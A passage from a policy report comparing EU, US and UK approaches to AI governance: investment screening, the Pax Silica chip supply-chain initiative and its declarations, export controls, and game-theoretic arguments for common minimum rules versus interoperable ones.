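**Parallel timetables** would take the authorities little effort, since the first stages are already similar. Under the new regulation, when a deal needs approval in several EU countries, the investor should try to file everywhere on the same day and mention the other filings, and the countries should try to align the dates of their decisions. The fund in the example could voluntarily do the same with its American and British filings. The main difficulty is that each authority's clock starts only when it accepts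 the filing as complete, and an authority that wants more time can ask another question.

**Confidentiality waivers** would let the authorities discuss the file. CFIUS must normally keep secret even the fact that a company has filed, and EU countries can use the information they receive only for its original purpose, unless the source explicitly agrees otherwise. Competition authorities often ask merging companies for waivers, and screening authorities could do the same. Some investors would refuse, fearing that one government's doubts would spread to the others. The Treasury could encourage investors to agree by making a waiver part of the fast track. But a waiver covers only what the parties supplied, not the governments' own intelligence.

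Shared risk alerts matter most when each deal looks harmless alone. A fund might buy 15 per cent of five AI companies in five countries and gain a view of the whole industry without any single authority noticing. Under the EU's new regulation, the Commission can issue an opinion on several investments taken together. By July 2027 it must also set up a secure database of deals since October 2020, with their outcomes to be included later. American and British officials will not have access, but the regulation allows the Commission and member states to co-operate with screening authorities outside the EU. Authorities on both sides could at least warn each other that an investor has broken its conditions or hidden its owners.

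The partners would have to believe that such alerts were about security. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, argue that it is unclear whether American export controls serve security, industrial policy or government revenue, and that EU countries disagree about China. A European official might similarly wonder whether an American warning was meant to keep a rival investor out. Alerts should therefore state the facts behind the concern so that the recipient can check them. Calcara and Meyers recommend joint risk assessments, which would help officials understand each other's concerns before a deal is at stake.

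**Aligning the conditions** that authorities place on investments would prevent the most serious conflicts. CFIUS can require that certain facilities and operations stay only in the United States. Under the EU regulation, a member state can require that specific data be stored and processed within the Union. If CFIUS and a member state applied these conditions to the same training data, the company could not comply with both and would have to split the data or give up the investment.

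Most conditions are easier to combine. All three authorities might want to keep the fund's director out of technical discussions and stop the fund from seeing the model's weights. They could agree on wording and accept reports from one independent monitor. CFIUS already uses outside monitors and auditors, though it may insist on approving them. Each authority should tell the others before relaxing a condition, because they may have relied on that condition.

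Governments could put some of these arrangements into trade agreements. CFIUS reports that in 2025 the United States for the first time secured commitments on investment security in reciprocal trade and investment agreements, but CFIUS does not name the other countries.

### Why final decisions stay national

EU law leaves national security solely to each member state, so the Commission itself can't approve or block the fund's investment. The governments also have different things to protect. The host country may worry about losing a rare European AI developer, while the United States may be more concerned about what the Californian researchers know. A British official who accepted the American decision would still not know whether the London engineers worked on something sensitive for the UK's armed forces.

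Secret evidence is an obstacle here, as it is for model tests. The new regulation entitles the parties to challenge a screening decision in court, so a European government that blocked the fund because of an American intelligence report might have to defend its decision without being able to show the report to the court.

A drawback of national decisions is that the host country receives the investment and the jobs, while some of the risk may fall on its neighbours. The regulation gives those neighbours a right to comment and to receive an explanation within seven days of the decision taking effect, but no veto. If the company operated in only one country, a lenient government could let the deal through against every other government's advice.

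In the example, the fund has less room to exploit this. The United States could impose conditions on the Californian subsidiary or demand its sale, and the UK could restrict access to the work done in London. To buy the whole company, the fund therefore has to satisfy whichever of the three governments is strictest on each point. This protects security better than mutual recognition would, but one slow authority can delay the entire deal.

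## What would a trusted AI supply chain ask of its members?

A trusted supply chain is a network of suppliers and buyers whose governments accept one another's security safeguards for chips, minerals, data centres and models. Member governments would need closely matching export controls on the most sensitive goods, but they could accept one another's data-centre inspections without writing identical rules. The most ambitious attempt, the US-led Pax Silica initiative, has grown quickly since December 2025, but its members have so far signed only political declarations.

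### Who makes what

Frontier models depend on goods and services from many countries, and a few of those countries have no close rival at their stage of production.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Why buyers can't easily switch |
|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | China for rare earths and gallium | New refineries take years to build and struggle to match Chinese prices |
| Chip design | United States, above all Nvidia | Developers have written their software for Nvidia's chips |
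| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon |
| Chemicals and optics | Japan, Germany | Factories test each material for months before they use it |
| Manufacturing | Taiwan; South Korea for memory | A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs experienced staff |
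| Frontier models | United States, then China | Few developers have enough chips and researchers |

The United States can stop Nvidia from selling a chip, but Nvidia can't get the chip made without Taiwanese factories and machines from the Dutch company ASML. China can withhold refined minerals but can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. Services matter too, because a chip factory needs its suppliers' engineers to maintain its machines, and a company without its own data centre has to rent computing power.

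Most of Pax Silica's founders qualified because they hold one of these bottlenecks, according to *Pax Silica* by CEPA, a Washington think tank. The EU holds one of the most important through ASML. But *Pax Silica* by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

### The Cold War precedent

In 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. They coordinated their export controls through it for more than four decades, and it had 17 members by the end.

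CoCom's members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, but each government issued its own licences and punished violations by its own companies. A member needed every other member's consent to make an exception for a listed item. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not penalise a government that enforced the lists badly.

That weakness became obvious in the 1980s. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools for shaping ship propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The exporters had described the tools as simpler models that were not on the lists. American officials believed the tools helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. CoCom could do little, so the US Congress sanctioned the two companies in 1988.

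The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also has common lists, but members cannot veto each other's sales. Russia is a member and can block additions to the lists. Governments that want to restrict AI chips or chip-making machines therefore have to agree in smaller groups, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did for some advanced machines in 2023.

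### The rule that divided the EU

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced American chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries could buy chips up to a cap, which data-centre operators could exceed with special approval.

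Ten EU countries were in the top tier, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle tier, where each country had a default ceiling for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could train a model just above California's compute threshold in about 99 days, and would have used half of Poland's three-year allowance.

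The EU is a single market, so a German company can normally send servers to its Polish subsidiary without a customs check. Under the diffusion rule, the same transfer could have needed an American licence. The company would have had a reason to build its data centre in Germany even if Poland offered cheaper land and power.

The rule also introduced American export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The controls would have limited which foreigners could hold a copy of these models, using the same threshold that other rules use to determine which developers must write a safety framework.

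The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. One of its reasons was the damage to relations with middle-tier countries. The episode explains why the European Commission later wanted the EU to join Pax Silica as a bloc.

### The Pax Silica Declaration

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This list comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Some later accounts give more founders, including Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), which counts eleven, perhaps because it includes countries that joined soon afterwards.

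The *Pax Silica Declaration*, reproduced by the Lithuanian government, covers the whole chain from minerals and energy to frontier models. The signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against unfair trade practices such as dumping, and strengthen investment security. They also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. On export controls and similar measures, they recognise only the importance of co-operating to enforce their "respective policies".

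The word "respective" lets every signatory keep its own rules, so the declaration is closer to interoperability than to harmonisation. It is also much looser than CoCom, with no list of controlled goods, no test for admission, no voting procedure and no way to suspend a member.

The EU hesitated before joining. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reported that Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, which put pressure on Brussels to act for all 27 countries. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, but France and several others asked who would govern the initiative and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to decide on export controls and investment screening. After consulting the US State Department, the Commission assured member states that the declaration was not legally binding and would not interfere with the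 EU's internal decisions.

The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026, during the initiative's second summit in Washington. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international co-operation as part of Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands joined separately at about the same time. Bean counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

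### The AI Opportunity statement

The summit also produced a separate text on regulation, which 35 countries signed. News reports often call it the Declaration on AI Opportunity, but its official title, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy and minerals, and will explore exporting AI technology together.

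MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In the statement's own, milder wording, signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", and nothing in the text requires a government to repeal or weaken a safety law. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, put it more strongly at the summit. According to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), he said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

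It is unclear whether the EU signed this statement. The Commission announced that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but that does not show that it also endorsed the text on regulation. Signing this statement would not have changed the AI Act, though it would have given American officials a sentence to quote whenever they thought the AI Office was too strict.

An EU representative told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026), while EU officials were discussing a wider technology dialogue with Washington on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. In the same article, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for partners to apply "similar standards" to controlled technologies instead of having rules imposed on them. The two positions are compatible because the EU was defending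 its domestic laws, while Sharaf was talking about controls on technology that crosses borders, where closely matching rules are more useful.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader security pact in November 2026. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

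The declaration identifies two kinds of assets that the signatories will protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026):

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to the supply chain. They include technologies that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if it stole or bought them.
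- **Critical infrastructure** means the physical and digital systems that support the supply chain and essential services, such as ports, transport, communications and energy networks. Disruption, hostile control or exposure of the data in these systems could cause the signatories significant harm.

The signatories also proposed five working groups, on the following subjects:

1. pro-innovation policy frameworks
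2. the adoption of "super intelligence" in key economic sectors
3. supply chain co-operation
4. safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
5. the security and resilience of super intelligence.

Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. They were commenting on a proposal that the signatories may have changed before signing, but the published definitions give the objections some support.

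CoCom's lists set technical limits, such as how many axes a machine tool could move along at once, so that an exporter could tell whether a particular product was controlled. The San Francisco definitions contain no such limits. "Knowledge" could include a trade secret about chip manufacturing or a university course on the same subject, and the software that schedules lorries at Rotterdam could count as critical infrastructure. A government that signed now would not know what it was agreeing to protect, although a working group could add detail later.

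The declaration also applies the term "super intelligence" to a supply chain that exists today, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and has no category for super intelligence, so if a working group wrote guidance on its security, European officials would have to work out which models the guidance covered.

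The working group on policy frameworks is probably the main reason for the concern about autonomy. The other four groups deal mainly with industry and security, but this one could discuss the signatories' AI laws. Its conclusions would not be binding, and the declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national policies instead of a common policy. But the State Department described the result as a partnership with "a common baseline", and the EU's 27 governments would have struggled to agree on a baseline that nobody had yet written.

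### French and Chinese criticism

France has been among the most vocal critics of Pax Silica inside the EU. French officials described it as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Euronews, and as contrary to the EU's policy of relying less on foreign suppliers. The Commission replied that the declaration isn't binding, which addresses the legal worry, but Europe can still become commercially dependent through its purchases without signing anything. Under a separate trade agreement with the United States, the EU is due to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

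Helberg defended the initiative by calling digital sovereignty, the effort to build AI infrastructure at home, "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). That was unlikely to persuade the French government, but he had a practical point, since no European country could reproduce the whole supply chain alone.

*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University warning that the United States could use its laws to restrict what European companies do with chips and AI equipment, and could press them to buy American products. The first warning is well founded, since American export law already applies when American chips are re-exported from one foreign country to another. But that law applied before Europe joined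 Pax Silica and would still apply if Europe left.

The other Chinese argument concerns exclusion. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. The State Department had already described Pax Silica at its launch as a "positive-sum partnership" that was not meant to isolate anyone, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

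American policy has since become harder to reconcile with that answer. By August 2026 the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement to choose between the US-led coalition and a competing Chinese framework, according to *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Choosing could be expensive for a country that buys both Chinese solar panels and American chips for its data centres.

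Sympathetic analysts in Washington also have complaints. CEPA finds the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague. Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, notes that critics object to the absence of Canada and Mexico, but considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind if it can offer its partners clear benefits. Canada's absence is particularly odd because the United States trusts the country enough to relax its investment rules for Canadian buyers. It has not done the same for Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, so it evidently has no single list of trusted countries.

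### A system for checking cargo

Pax Silica's most concrete project so far is Pax Pass, a system for checking shipments of chips, minerals and similar goods. It is due to start in Panama and could become part of a wider network called the Silicon Highway. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes how the system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to estimate each shipment's risk, and speed up processing for qualifying cargo. Customs officers would still make the decisions under their own national laws.

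The system would also verify shipments cryptographically. Typically, the sender adds a digital signature to the shipping record, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid. This would expose a forged document, but it can't prove that a crate contains what the sender wrote. Toshiba Machine's false description of its tools would have had a valid signature, so customs officers would still have to open some crates.

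The State Department accepted applications from 12 to 20 August 2026, with a funding ceiling of $50 million. The money is meant to cover both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. The public listing gave the total funding as $0, which the department had not explained, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received an award. Bean's commentary mentions a request to Congress for $50 billion, a figure that is a thousand times the ceiling in the funding notice and almost certainly a slip.

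A separate Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor infrastructure is also still mostly a plan. The State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate $250 million, but that doesn't mean Congress has provided the money.

Cargo checks could help governments enforce export controls if customs offices in different countries can read the same records. The department left it to applicants to propose the technical standard for connecting these offices, so the winning company's format could become the common one by default. European customs offices would have more influence over the standard if the EU proposed an open format before the pilot expanded.

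### The June directive on Anthropic's models

Governments can restrict access to a model as well as to the chips that run it. The export control directive of 12 June 2026 barred people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. President Trump cited national security, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Experts feared that attackers could use Mythos to find software flaws.

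The directive excluded people by citizenship, so a British security researcher was in the same position as a Russian one. Six months earlier, the UK had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, whose signatories promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. That promise evidently did not prevent the restriction. The EU signed the declaration 13 days after the directive, but also cited the affair as a reason for more digital sovereignty.

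G7 leaders met in France a few days after the directive and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might have allowed access to the models despite it. The partners could have been countries or companies, and they would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences. In August, *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, described Washington's use of export controls on chips and models as "somewhat erratic". Public reporting does not make clear on what terms the restriction on the two models ended, or whether the government ever applied it to foreign officials.

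On its face, the directive could have blocked a foreign regulator. Most staff at the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute are not American citizens, and a ban on foreign nationals has no obvious exception for employees of friendly governments. Travelling to San Francisco would not have helped them, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

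US export rules exempt some exports to agencies of co-operating governments. Relying on this exemption would have been risky, because the US government can impose stricter terms in a specific directive and because the AI Office belongs to the EU, which is not a national government. Anthropic would have needed an explicit licence before letting European officials test either model.

The members of a trusted supply chain could prevent this conflict by agreeing on the licence in advance. The licence could name the regulators, allow access only for evaluation, require a secure room and let the exporting government vet individual testers. The United States could still revoke the licence, but it would have to do so deliberately, whereas under a general ban on foreigners it could shut out an allied regulator without having considered whether it should.

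### What members would have to do

Pax Silica's declarations don't set out any duties that a government could check. A membership agreement would need to, and a single order of chips illustrates most of those duties. Suppose a cloud company in Finland orders 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, designed in California and made in Taiwan, and plans to rent a third of them to a customer outside the network.

Members would most need matching rules on **export licences**. The Finnish, Taiwanese and American authorities should agree on which chips need a licence and which buyers are unacceptable, or customers will order through the most lenient country. They could keep separate licensing offices if they shared their refusals. Within the EU, a country that wants to approve a sale must already consult any member state that has recently refused an essentially identical one. A wider network could copy that procedure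 without adopting CoCom's requirement for unanimity, which let one member hold up everybody's exports.

**Checks on customers** have to continue after the chips arrive. Traditional export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but the customer in this example rents about 3,300 chips over the internet. At half their top speed, these would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 70 days, enough to train a model that the EU would presume to pose systemic risk. Members could require cloud companies to find out who owns any customer that rents more than an agreed number of chips for longer than an agreed time, and what the chips are for. Cloud companies should ask the same questions in every member country, so that a customer refused in Finland can't give a different account in Singapore.

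**Location checks** would show whether the chips had stayed in Finland. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the response time gives a maximum distance. If the chip responds within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A smuggled chip 7,000 kilometres away would take at least about 47 milliseconds to respond.

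A slow network can make a chip in a permitted location appear too far away, so a failed check should prompt an inquiry before any penalty. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and copies it to a device near the server. Members could also track how the chips are used, which would help with rented chips but could reveal a customer's business to whoever runs the system.

Inspectors could instead check a sample of the chips in person. If 200 of the 10,000 had gone missing, a random sample of 150 serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Members could accept one another's inspectors for this job, because checking chips requires no judgement about national policy.

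**Data-centre security** would protect the models as well as the chips. Members might ask data centres to vet staff, control entry, record who has access to model weights and limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the servers holding the weights could send out only 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, and the operator would have a good chance of noticing. Text answers use little bandwidth, so this limit need not affect most customers.

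Mutual recognition looks most promising for security, because measures such as locked doors and upload limits work the same way in Finland as in Japan, and inspectors can test them. Members would need a common minimum standard and some confidence in each other's inspectors, but each could write its own laws to meet that standard.

Companies would also want one approval that several governments accept. A data centre that passed an inspection in one member country could receive a fixed-term certificate, and suppliers in other member countries could rely on it when shipping more chips there. Without shared approval, the network would mainly add American requirements to those its members already have to meet.

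### How to suspend a member

A member might enforce the rules badly, or its government might change and stop enforcing them. CoCom gave other members no formal remedy other than punishing individual companies. A better agreement would let members respond in steps, suspending first a single data centre or exporter, then one type of licence, and a whole country only as a last resort. Similarly, the 1998 product-testing agreement allowed regulators to suspend a single laboratory.

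It is difficult to decide who should have the power to suspend a member. If suspension required unanimity, the accused member could veto it. If the United States could decide alone, its partners would risk losing their chips over an unrelated trade dispute. A vote by a large majority, excluding the accused member, would avoid both problems, but the United States would have to give up some control over its own exports. It is more likely to keep the final say on American chips and agree to consult the others first, perhaps with a fixed notice period except in emergencies.

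Suspension also affects future deliveries much more than past ones. The other members could stop new shipments, maintenance and software updates, but 10,000 chips already in Finland would keep running. A country that had already filled its data centres would have less to lose by breaking the rules, so the network should check new members most carefully before the first large delivery.

The EU would be a hard member to suspend. The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the whole bloc, but national authorities issue the export licences. If one country's licensing office failed, the partners could suspend the entire EU and punish 26 blameless countries. If they suspended only the country at fault, they would divide the single market, as the diffusion rule would have done, and chips could still reach that country from its neighbours without a customs check. The EU could avoid this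 choice by letting the Commission inspect national licensing offices and halt transfers of advanced chips to a country that fails. Its governments would then have to accept much closer supervision of a power they have largely kept for themselves.

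## When do different rules fail, and would identical rules do better?

Different rules work well enough when they differ only because governments prefer their own forms and methods, but they fail when one government can gain by being laxer while its neighbours bear part of the risk. Governments then need a common minimum, but even identical laws would achieve little unless each government could check that the others enforced them.

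Two small games illustrate the difference. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and a higher number means a better result.

### The format game

Suppose the EU's AI Office and California each have a format for developers' filings. Each would like both regulators to use its own.

| | California uses the EU format | California uses its own format |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Office uses the EU format** | AI Office 3, California 2 | 1 each |
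| **AI Office uses California's format** | 1 each | AI Office 2, California 3 |

Both regulators do better with a common format than with a mismatch, but each has a reason to wait for the other to adopt its format. They can avoid this standoff by keeping their own formats and translating between them, for example with a crosswalk. Each then gets the 3 points it would get if both used its format, minus 0.5 for the translation, or 2.5. The total is 5, the same as with a common format. The arrangement is also stable, because a regulator that stopped translating would fall to 1 and one that switched to the other's format would get 2.

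If translating between formats costs each regulator less than 0.5, the regulators do better in total with two formats than with one. If it costs more than 1, a common format is better even for the regulator that gives up its own.

A shared evidence format becomes more valuable as more countries regulate, even if their rules stay different. Two regulators need one crosswalk between them, but ten would need 45 to cover every pair. If each of the ten translated into the shared format instead, they would need only ten crosswalks.

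### The laxity game

Suppose each of two governments can be strict or lax with developers that keep dangerous models on its territory. A lax government attracts investment, but both countries share the danger.

| | Government B is strict | Government B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Government A is strict** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Government A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

Each government gains a point by being lax, whatever the other does. Both are therefore lax and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Mutual recognition alone makes this worse, because a developer could get approval from a lax government and use it in a strict country, whose regulator would have given up its own check.

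The two governments need a common floor, a minimum standard that either may exceed. But signing the same text does not remove the incentive to be lax, because a government can pass a strict law and barely enforce it. The agreement must therefore impose a penalty larger than the one point a government gains from laxity, for instance by withdrawing recognition or access to chips. If the partners discover only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed two points.

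The game assumes that lax rules don't harm a government's own people enough to make it tighten them, which is not always true. Illinois added an audit requirement that California and New York lack, without needing any other state to promise the same.

### Which game fits which rules

| Rules | What a lax government could gain | Who bears the risk | Closest game | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
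| Filings | Little, unless developers can choose the easiest filing | Mostly its own public | Format | A common form |
| Thresholds | Little for models on sale, more for models that developers use only internally | Its own users, or everyone if a model escapes | Mostly format | A common way of counting |
| Model security | Cheaper data centres | Everyone, because thieves can use a copy anywhere | Laxity | A common floor with inspections |
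| Exports | Sales | Every partner that restricts the same goods | Laxity | Matching lists and shared refusals |

Thresholds fit the format game mainly because the laws apply where a model is offered, wherever its developer is based. As Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, the AI Act binds any provider whose models reach users in the EU. A country that raised its own threshold would therefore not free its developers from European duties unless they gave up their European customers. It could still attract companies that want to train and test dangerous models without releasing them.

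Exports fit the laxity game best, and both outcomes have occurred. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU and the US drew up a common list of high-priority goods to keep from the Russian arms industry, including microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools. Calcara and Meyers consider this a success.

Controls on China have gone less well. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales, while Washington regularly granted export licences to some American makers of chip-making equipment. American officials could answer that ASML was earning a growing share of its revenue in China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip in return for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has about six times the processing performance of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. An ally that had refused similar sales would be like the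 strict government that gets 1.

### Arguments for identical rules

Security against theft provides the best argument for identical rules, because the least careful country largely determines the risk for everyone. Suppose a company keeps copies of a model in ten countries, and the chance of theft within a year is 1 per cent in nine of them and 20 per cent in the tenth. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.8, or about 27 per cent. Halving the risk in each of the nine careful countries would reduce the total only to about 24 per cent, while bringing the tenth country down to 1 per cent would reduce it to just under 10 per cent. This is a good reason for a common security standard, but it doesn't require the ten countries to share rules on transparency, audits or fines.

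Supporters of identical rules also worry that developers will relocate. Moving its head office would gain a developer little, since it would still have to follow the rules wherever it sells. But it could move its riskiest experiments to a lenient country, and the breach of Hugging Face in July showed that a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Common minimum rules should therefore cover testing and internal use, and are less necessary for products already on the market.

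A single text would also spare companies doubts over small differences in wording, such as "handle" in New York's law and "approach" in California's. However, two regulators or courts can read the same sentence differently, and an official crosswalk would be politically easier and remove much of the doubt.

Some Europeans hoped the Brussels effect would produce common rules without negotiation. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) reports doubts from two scholars at a conference in June. Joseph Dunne of George Washington University said the AI Act was meant to repeat the effect but was unlikely to do so. Andreas Jungherr of the University of Bamberg called the idea "Brussels fan fiction" and cited the high compliance costs of the EU's data protection law as a warning to other countries.

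These were opinions given at a conference, and they may be too pessimistic about some duties. A developer trains a model once, so tests it runs for the EU benefit users everywhere. But it has no similar reason to give other governments the access that the AI Office can demand. The Brussels effect could therefore spread European testing practices but not European enforcement.

### What the cost estimates measure

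Identical rules should save companies money, but published figures give little indication of how much. Nagrath argues in an article published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the AI Act's costs. According to the article, American chatbots receive more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic, and seven of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations are American, while one is European. These figures are reasonable evidence about which companies will pay, but they don't show how large the costs will be.

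The article also relies on maximum fines, which it puts at 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) explains that this ceiling applies to banned uses of AI. The ceiling for a large developer of general-purpose models is 3 per cent.

The difference is large for a company like Microsoft, Nagrath's main example, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. A 7 per cent fine would be about $19.7 billion, more than that projected AI revenue. A 3 per cent fine would be about $8.5 billion, which could still exceed what Microsoft earns from models alone. Both figures are maximum penalties for breaking the law and don't measure the cost of complying with it.

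ITIF has long received money from large technology companies. Its figures may still be right, but this funding is a reason to look for an estimate based on developers' actual spending. The estimate should exclude safety work that developers would have done without the law, since the largest were already writing safety frameworks.

It should also separate the savings from identical rules from those that different but compatible rules could achieve. Suppose a developer spends $10 million complying with the EU's rules and $10 million complying with California's, and $8 million of each amount pays for the same tests. If both regulators accepted one set of tests, the developer would save $8 million. Identical rules with a single filing would save $10 million, so harmonisation would save only $2 million more than interoperability.

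The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* argues that the AI Act can hardly be responsible for Europe's weakness in AI, because many of its provisions have not yet taken effect. It names fragmented capital markets, energy costs, and shortages of talent, computing power and data as more immediate barriers. The article draws on conversations during a study tour in December 2025 and doesn't measure the effects of these barriers.

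Estimates of the cost of European self-reliance need the same caution. GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* puts the cost at more than €4 trillion but doesn't explain the calculation or state over how many years Europe would spend the money. GMF exists to promote transatlantic ties, so it too has an interest in the answer.

### Arguments against identical rules

Identical rules can spread one regulator's mistake to all the others. Suppose three regulators each use a test that misses a certain danger 20 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss the danger in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³), compared with 20 per cent if the regulators share one test. In practice, separate tests would fall somewhere between these figures, because testers read the same research and often use the same software. Regulators could keep much of the protection that separate tests give by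 adopting an identical duty to test but using different methods.

Common rules are also slower to revise. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval about seven months later, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Amending a treaty usually requires the consent of every party. Treaties can leave details such as thresholds to a technical committee, but governments would then have to accept updates that their own legislators have not approved.

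Another objection is that harmonisation ends useful experiments. This is true in principle, but comparison is difficult with so few frontier developers. Illinois's audits, for example, will also affect how the same companies behave in California and New York, so officials will have no unaudited group for comparison. They could learn more from differences in reporting rules, such as whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces earlier warnings or just incomplete reports. GMF's study-tour article recommends a central collection of audit reports, transparency reports and test results, which would help lawmakers learn from one another's laws.

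Legal traditions are probably the most lasting obstacle. Europe treats privacy as a fundamental right, while the United States treats it mainly as a matter of consumer protection. Public opinion differs less. Jungherr's institute surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in the military and policing, and found that Germans and Americans were similarly willing to accept most uses. Both were wary of weapons that select and kill people without human control.

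The survey suggests that voters might tolerate more shared rules than politicians assume, but it did not cover frontier model safety. Voters also can't protect an agreement in court, as two failed data agreements have shown. The GMF tour found more agreement among lawmakers on narrower subjects, especially children's safety and a short list of unacceptable uses, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Identical rules may be easier to achieve for a few prohibitions than for a whole system of supervision.

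### What the main parties want

The US government opposes international AI regulation. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump acknowledged that AI's risks need careful management but said the US would resist measures that stifle AI development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He argued that governments should stop treating each new technology as an entirely new problem.

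That position has some merit, because existing laws cover many harms and a mistaken global rule would be hard to undo. But Echikson and Bologa report that this autumn the Trump administration also blocked a French proposal for the G7 to coordinate safety evaluations and share information about risks and incidents. The French plan would not have required identical laws, so Washington's resistance extends to some forms of interoperability.

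It prefers promises from companies, such as the "morally binding" accord described in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). In the laxity game, such promises have the same weakness as an unenforced treaty, because a company that breaks its promise may gain an advantage over companies that keep theirs.

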